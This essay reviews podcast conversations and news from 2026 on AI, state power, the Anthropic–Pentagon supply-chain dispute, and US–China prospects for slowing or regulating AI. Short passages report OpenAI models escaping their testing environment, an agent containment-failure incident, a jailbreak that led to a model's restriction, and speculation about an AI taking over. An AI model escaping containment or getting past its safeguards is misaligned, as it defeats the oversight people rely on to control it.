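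He presented this as a feeling, and the history is more mixed than he suggested. The printing press weakened the Catholic Church, the nearest thing medieval Europe had to a central authority. AI is also as useful to governments as to their opponents. An agency that once needed thousands of analysts to read intercepted messages could use software to read all of them, which would continue the surveillance Kofinas had just described.

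The talk of decentralization reminded both men of *The Network State*, a book by the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan about communities that form online and eventually act like countries. Taylor said he hadn't read it. Kofinas had interviewed Srinivasan years before, though he cautioned that his memory of the discussion might be faulty. He recalled that Srinivasan seemed to think of society as a stack in which the upper layers, such as online communities, would come to control the base layer, the nation-state. That "never made causal sense" to Kofinas, because the state has a legal monopoly on force, can always escalate further than anyone who challenges it, and provides the security that every layer above it depends on.

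Taylor's argument led Kofinas to say he would have to rethink the base-layer metaphor if states can no longer keep their citizens safe in any meaningful way, since the layer would then support nothing. Small communities might pool their resources for security instead, he said, and "maybe the future ends up looking more confederal than federal." Members of a confederation keep most of the power and lend some of it to a common body, whereas a federation's central government has powers of its own. Taylor liked the idea and pointed out that Americans on both the far left and the far right now want more power for states and localities.

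Kofinas then argued against breaking a country into smaller units to deal with lone attackers, because this may make it more vulnerable to a large enemy. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, failed partly because the central government couldn't tax or enforce laws, and they also left the country exposed to foreign powers. Abraham Lincoln similarly feared that if the South seceded, Britain or France might ally with the Confederacy and threaten the United States as a whole. Kofinas added that great powers are stronger than ever in absolute terms, even as a single person gains the ability to bring down a whole network.

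This led him to ask whether China was still the main long-term adversary and, if so, whether the risk of lone-wolf attacks was "just the price we have to pay" for protection against a stronger enemy. Taylor set aside war and nuclear conflict between the great powers, which is a large assumption, and said the graver threat to stability comes from within, in China as well. People can now organize quickly, online and across borders, to challenge a government, and he expected that to happen far more often than wars between states. He expected governments to respond with force, which some of their citizens would see as authoritarian. Taylor thought this already explained the years of worldwide decline in political freedom that Freedom House had recorded. He expected some countries to end up with warlords and militias, and others to hand more power to localities and become freer.

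Taylor may well be right that unrest will be more common than war, but a war over Taiwan that turned nuclear could kill more people than decades of riots. Taylor excluded such a war before making the comparison. By leaving it out, he also misses how one danger can lead to the other. If a single person can mount an attack that looks like the work of a state, a government might blame the wrong country and retaliate. Westad's worry about terrorism fits this risk much better than Taylor's ranking does.

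Kofinas compared the present with Europe between the end of the Franco-Prussian War in 1871 and the collapse of Austria-Hungary in 1918, when empires threatened one another and faced nationalist movements from within. He called this a "three body problem". He had interviewed Westad less than three months earlier and may have had that conversation in mind. According to the summary, though, Westad's comparison is mainly about rising powers, while Kofinas gave equal weight to the movements inside the empires. Kofinas then asked whether governments should cooperate on arms control, which Taylor thought was hopeless.

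### The labs and the Pentagon

Taylor had seen the relationship between technology companies and the military from both sides. He joined Google in 2018 or 2019, shortly after it backed out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google employees had protested the work, and Taylor said the affair had left both the company and the government with bad feelings. He thought the split was dangerous because China's government and technology companies were not divided in this way, and China was turning AI into a weapon. He told Kofinas that he helped Google resume working with the security agencies. He wanted officials to know what the company was building, but not to monitor or control it directly.

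Kofinas asked how well the government now understood the frontier labs. Taylor called its understanding "pathetic" under administrations of both parties. He said an AI engineer could earn close to a million dollars a year including stock, compared with about $150,000 for a fairly senior civil servant. He also said that people with security clearances tend to assume secret reports tell them more than outsiders know. They spend their days in secure rooms without their phones and fall behind the people who are building things.

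By the time of that interview, the Pentagon was in a much worse dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the appeals court's opinion. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave him until February 27 to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180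 days.

A supply chain risk is normally a supplier that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage. Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts. One was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under that act can ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision. Anthropic filed its petition there on March 9 and challenged the other designation in California.

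The California judge ruled for Anthropic in late August, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The judge called the government's actions retaliation that violated the First Amendment and found that Anthropic had not received the hearing it was due beforehand. The judge also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Right after the designation, the department had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here."

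The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, holding by two votes to one that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk of the kind the 2018 act covers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, which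 is suggestive but a small sample.

The department has a reasonable argument about who should decide. A general who relies on a system doesn't want its manufacturer to rule out a lawful operation, and voters can't remove Amodei. But the department could have canceled the contract and bought a different model instead of treating a company that had refused its terms as if it were a hostile supplier.

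Kofinas and Dean Ball discussed the dispute in June 2026, in the paid hour of Episode 484. Ball had been the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so he wasn't a habitual critic of its policies. In March, The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026) reported that he considered the designation a nearly tyrannical attack on private property. When he spoke to Kofinas, he was about to join OpenAI as head of Strategic Futures. The job gave him an interest in the question, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic but would also suffer if the government could punish any lab that turned down a contract. It doesn't explain his view, though, since he already held it in March.

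According to Hidden Forces' *AI Governance and the National Security State*, Ball and Kofinas treated the dispute as a test case for relations between private labs and the security agencies. They also discussed how to build institutions that combine public and private authority. Ball thinks the power of superintelligence will come largely from being embedded in civilization's infrastructure, which would make control of that infrastructure extremely valuable to a government. He doesn't expect superintelligence to be one all-knowing machine.

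In another interview from that June, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball argued against letting the government monopolize frontier AI. He complained that senior officials had imposed global export controls on the models themselves "with about 90 minutes' notice". Foreign partners had told him they feared the Americans would turn off the models when angry, and the episode confirmed their fear. This is close to the back door that Maçães described, except that Washington was using it.

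Kofinas isn't known to have taken a side between Anthropic and the department. The dispute is mixed evidence for his suggestion that AI might shrink the power of the state. A cabinet secretary gave Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, three days to change its terms and shut it out of military work when it refused. But the government couldn't build its own replacement for Claude, and by the time the California judge ruled in August, it was already discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

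## Whether the AI race can be slowed or regulated

Near the end of his free hour with Miles Taylor in May 2026, Kofinas asked whether governments should pursue "something equivalent to arms control measures" for AI. He offered Chris McGuire's view as the alternative. As Kofinas described it on Hidden Forces, McGuire puts American technological dominance first and doubts that China would negotiate in good faith anyway. The question grew out of Kofinas and Taylor's discussion of lone attackers. Rival governments that both fear lone attackers have a reason to work together, but each would have to limit technology it also wants to use against the other.

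### McGuire on bargaining with China

Kofinas summarized McGuire fairly but left out part of his view. In a spring 2026 debate with McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sebastian Mallaby asked why the Biden administration hadn't offered in 2022 to control the spread of AI jointly with China. McGuire said officials had considered it but concluded that managing the technology together would be "profoundly more risky" than a world with a large American lead, which they thought they could get. They also expected little good faith from China because, in McGuire's view, Beijing sees arms control as something Washington used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War.

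McGuire worked on nuclear arms control earlier in his career and negotiated with Russia, so he isn't hostile to such agreements in general. He told Mallaby that the US should "obviously" talk with China about AI safety. He cited the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a thief or a rogue officer from arming a nuclear weapon. Washington quietly cooperated with Moscow on these locks because neither side wanted anyone to steal a warhead. McGuire thought no government would want an AI model in circulation that made biological weapons easy to build. Kofinas presented dominance and negotiation as alternatives, whereas McGuire thinks the US can compete fiercely and still make narrow safety deals, as long as it doesn't offer chips in exchange.

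Mallaby wanted a much bigger deal, modeled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let countries without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to build a bomb. Under his deal, the US and China would help supply AI to other countries that agreed not to release dangerous open-weight models. Users can strip the safeguards from such a model, and nobody can recall it once it is released. Mallaby contrasted this with a recent hack in Mexico, where Anthropic and OpenAI found that the attackers were using their models and then cut them off. He thought Washington and Beijing could enforce a ban because almost every other country depends on American chips and data centers, and only China could build a rival system.

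McGuire shared the worry about open models, although he warned that American rules on releasing them could raise free-speech problems. He also pointed out that China didn't join the nuclear treaty until 1992. A similar delay would make an AI treaty useless. Mallaby's bargain would also require Beijing to give up open models, and by McGuire's account Chinese companies make the best ones.

McGuire has argued that a big lead gives a country time to write careful rules, but the lead may be too short for that. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans*, from May 2026, Mallaby cited a US government study that put DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind the American frontier. Sebastian Raschka's December estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months. The two figures cover different models and use different methods, but Congress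 seldom writes a complicated law in even eight months.

### Taylor's encryption analogy

Taylor rejected both options Kofinas gave him. He said that power had moved over history from empires to monarchies, then to nation-states and democracies, and was now moving to networks of individuals. A US-China treaty would be "totally mismatched" with threats at that level. He said he would bet everything he owned that the two governments "cannot and will not" reach an accord with any lasting effect on emerging technology.

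Taylor's evidence was the encryption fight that followed the San Bernardino attack. As he remembers it, Congress split about evenly over requiring back doors into encrypted devices. A decade later, he said, no one in Washington was arguing for them. Congress never passed a law to settle the question. People wanted secure devices and would have bought phones from another country if Congress had required back doors. Taylor thinks AI has reached the same point, so people will have to defend themselves because they can't count on "cyber 911". They could, for example, use AI agents to guard their networks and perhaps hack the attacker in return.

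Encryption is a poor comparison for training a frontier model. An encryption program is a small piece of software, based on published mathematics, that runs on any laptop and works just as well when copied, while a frontier model needs a huge number of scarce chips and enough electricity to run them. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, a mid-2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society described a Chinese food delivery company that had trained a model close to the frontier on 50,000 Huawei chips. He offered this as evidence against export controls, but even this surprise entrant needed a very large cluster. Graylin put the price of a one-gigawatt data center at $45 billion to $50 billion, and a government can find a building like that and cut off its power.

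A month after Taylor made his bet, the US government showed that it could get a frontier model taken down. Schneider recounted that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model in the world, on a Tuesday in June 2026, and that it was offline by Friday. The Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access, apparently because of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. About two weeks later, according to Graylin, OpenAI needed the department's approval for every customer of its own new model. These events contradict Taylor's broader claim that governments can't control such technology, but not his prediction about treaties, since one government was acting alone against companies on its own soil.

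The analogy works much better for models that anyone can download. McGuire told Mallaby that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Someday a small open model on a personal computer might be able to do the most dangerous things, and he admitted, "I don't think we have good answers" to that. Graylin noted that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has only 93 million parameters and can run on his laptop. Limits on large data centers would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it. The delay could still be useful because it would give people time to build the local defenses that Taylor wants.

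Governments may also have a second chance to stop biological weapons, the threat Taylor ranked first, because someone who designs a virus on a laptop still has to make it. Graylin says the machines for synthesizing such material come from the US or China, and he wants both governments to have those machines block anything that matches a list of dangerous signatures. Screening would miss dangerous sequences that weren't on the list, and older machines without it would remain in use. But an agreement between the two states would directly obstruct a lone attacker, which Taylor said such agreements couldn't do.

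### The lab that was supposed to get there first

Governments and labs could do more to slow AI than Taylor allowed, but competition gives them a reason not to. Kofinas had discussed this in March 2026 with Mallaby, the biographer of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. According to Hidden Forces' *The God Machine*, they talked about the "singleton" scenario, in which one safety-minded lab would develop artificial general intelligence on behalf of humanity. A lab far ahead of its rivals could spend an extra year testing a model without worrying about being overtaken.

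Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. He was skeptical of language models early on. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended any remaining hope of a singleton. Google and OpenAI were now competing for the same customers, and a cautious lab could lose them by waiting.

In the paid hour, Kofinas and Mallaby asked whether the character of people such as OpenAI's Sam Altman matters when the pressure is this strong. They also discussed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view of humanity's odds of surviving the transition, and Yann LeCun's dismissal of the idea that AI threatens human existence. They finished by asking why safety had faded from public debate. The episode summary attributes this to geopolitical and commercial pressures that had made it "nearly impossible to slow down", although nobody had resolved the original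 concerns. The summary doesn't credit either man with this explanation.

Safety soon returned to public debate. That summer OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from their testing environment, and Mallaby spoke of the "terror" of recent progress in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, as the Center for AI Safety reported that month in *AISN #81*.

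The claim about slowing down has held up better. In the first week of September, guests on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026) debated whether AI companies needed to coordinate their pace and whether they could. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Tuesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that Thursday. The Commerce Department's intervention in June had evidently not held Anthropic back for long.

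### Who would benefit from safety rules

Kofinas returned to the subject during that surge of attention. In September 2026 he released Episode 498 of Hidden Forces, *Will AI Really Kill Us All?*, with Harper Reed and John Borthwick, the investor who had introduced him to Taylor. Its one-sentence description lists the risks of AI agents, the US-China arms race, and the danger that "safety narratives become instruments of regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep out competitors.

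If a government required a license and months of testing before anyone could release a capable model, OpenAI could hire a department to handle the paperwork, while a company of ten people might have to give up. If license holders also had to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, nobody could legally release an open-weight one. The largest labs would then face fewer rivals and could say, perhaps sincerely, that they had asked for the rules to protect the public.

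Reed and Borthwick have a stake in this. Reed runs 2389 Research, a startup that automates work with teams of AI agents. Borthwick's firm, betaworks, invests in young AI companies and had Hugging Face, which distributes open models, in its first accelerator class. Strict licensing could hurt both businesses, but so could runaway agents. A panel in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* started with an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, then discussed incident reporting, how to keep people from abusing a reporting system, and liability for crimes that agents commit.

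The worry about regulatory capture is stronger for some rules than for others. A startup can easily report that one of its agents has escaped, and a rule that applies only above a high level of compute wouldn't affect it, but a rule requiring a license for every model would. A lab that exaggerates a danger to burden its competitors may still be describing a real danger. So the capture argument is a good reason to look closely at who drafts a rule, but it doesn't settle whether AI might kill people.

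The description attributes these subjects to Reed and Borthwick jointly and includes no opinion from Kofinas, so the warning about capture can't be counted as his. He and Borthwick have discussed such matters for years. Hidden Forces released their conversation about superintelligence and simulation in October 2017, two months before Kofinas's monologue on machine intelligence. This shows a long-standing interest, but not that they agree about regulation.

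### Graylin's case against the race

American lab leaders often answer calls for a slowdown by pointing to China. Graylin, who worked in China for most of the past two decades, disputed this argument on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The President's Inbox*. He told James Lindsay that he had just watched an interview in which Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they would like to slow down but couldn't because China wouldn't. He called this "complete BS". Graylin has apparently never been a guest on *Hidden Forces*.

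Kofinas thinks the United States and China want different things from AI. Many people in Silicon Valley and Washington expect the first country with human-level AI to use it to build something far smarter and then dominate everyone else. He says China mostly wants AI that is good enough to use across its economy. Its AI Plus plan aims to get AI into 70 percent of industry in four or five years and 90 percent in nine or ten. By his figures, American companies spend over a trillion dollars a year on AI and Chinese companies spend $50 billion to $80 billion, yet Chinese models score within two or three percent of American ones on benchmarks.

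Graylin also says China regulates AI more than Europe does. Its Cyberspace Administration has checked 700 or 800 models before release. Chinese rules cover the labeling of AI-generated material, the sources of training data and addictive content, and labs are liable for harm their models cause. He acknowledges that the checks before release also cover propaganda. A government that censors chatbots won't necessarily agree to limit their capabilities, so these rules are weak evidence that Beijing would accept a slowdown. But they count against the American argument that any regulation means losing to China, because Chinese labs have needed approval for their models for several years and are still close behind American ones.

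His best evidence that China isn't racing was its refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips. They were perhaps twice as good as anything Huawei made, but Beijing preferred to save the market for Chinese suppliers. He argued that a country desperate to reach human-level AI first would have bought them. That evidence looks weaker now that Washington has approved so many chip sales to Chinese buyers. Beijing may care more about independence than speed, while Chinese companies want all the compute they can get.

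Graylin and McGuire disagree most about how much a short lead matters. Graylin doubts that even a vastly intelligent machine could take over quickly, because it would still need access to the world and time for experiments. If so, a lab that delays three months to test its model loses very little. McGuire doesn't expect a sudden takeover either, but he thinks any lead helps, especially in hacking, where the side with the better AI has the advantage. The Commerce Department was worried enough about Fable 5 to restrict it within days, which suggests that officials think a single generation of models can matter.

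Graylin wants the two countries to set up hotlines, so that neither mistakes a terrorist attack for an attack by the other, and to warn each other about weaknesses in their banks and power grids. He also proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Countries would pool their data centers to build one very capable model, which companies would adapt for their own customers. The proposal revives the hope for a singleton, this time built by governments instead of DeepMind. It would end a great deal of duplicated spending, but it would also give China a share in the strongest American technology, a concession McGuire refuses to make in exchange for cooperation.

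### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have taken up the least demanding of these ideas. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed safety guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026, around the time Kofinas interviewed Taylor. After another summit in September, the US announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

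Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

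The incident channel resembles Graylin's hotline and fits McGuire's precedent of rivals cooperating on safety. It could prevent retaliation against the wrong country if officials on both sides answer. But nothing reported from these meetings limits what either country may train, sell or release, and there is no sign of Mallaby's ban on dangerous open models, so Taylor hasn't lost his bet.

The promise about military decisions would be hard to check even if it were written down. A commander who approves a list of targets in ten seconds and one who studies it for an hour are both involved in the decision, and without a text, the two governments haven't said which they mean. A limit on training would also be hard to check, since inspectors would need to know about models that labs haven't released. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Mind the Gaps*, Mallaby's look ahead to 2027, published on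 December 2, starts from the gap between those models and the ones the public can use.

### What Kofinas favors

Kofinas has apparently never said publicly whether he wants binding safety rules, a slowdown or an AI agreement with China. The episode summaries don't settle the question, and each probably reflects its guest's views. In 2025 Hidden Forces listed "regulatory red-tape" among the factors that could shape the arms race, which sounds like a complaint about rules. The Mallaby summary is closer to a complaint that nobody can slow down. The description of the Reed and Borthwick episode warns about the misuse of safety arguments.

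Kofinas's own remarks to Taylor are more about whether regulation can work than whether it should exist. He had already doubted that a central bureaucracy could manage AI, and he did not object to the encryption analogy, telling Taylor, "you're blowing my mind right now." Moments later, he expressed alarm at the speed of events by recalling the "luxury of time" that people had in 2017, but that alarm is compatible with wanting a pause, a faster American program or better local defenses.

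Kofinas came a little closer to taking a position in his spoken introduction to the episode. He said that he and Taylor would end the paid hour by using the history of the nuclear age to argue that humanity has survived such technologies before and has an obligation to do so again. This precedent is awkward for Taylor because governments got through the nuclear age partly by relying on the arms control treaties that he had just dismissed as tools of the last century.
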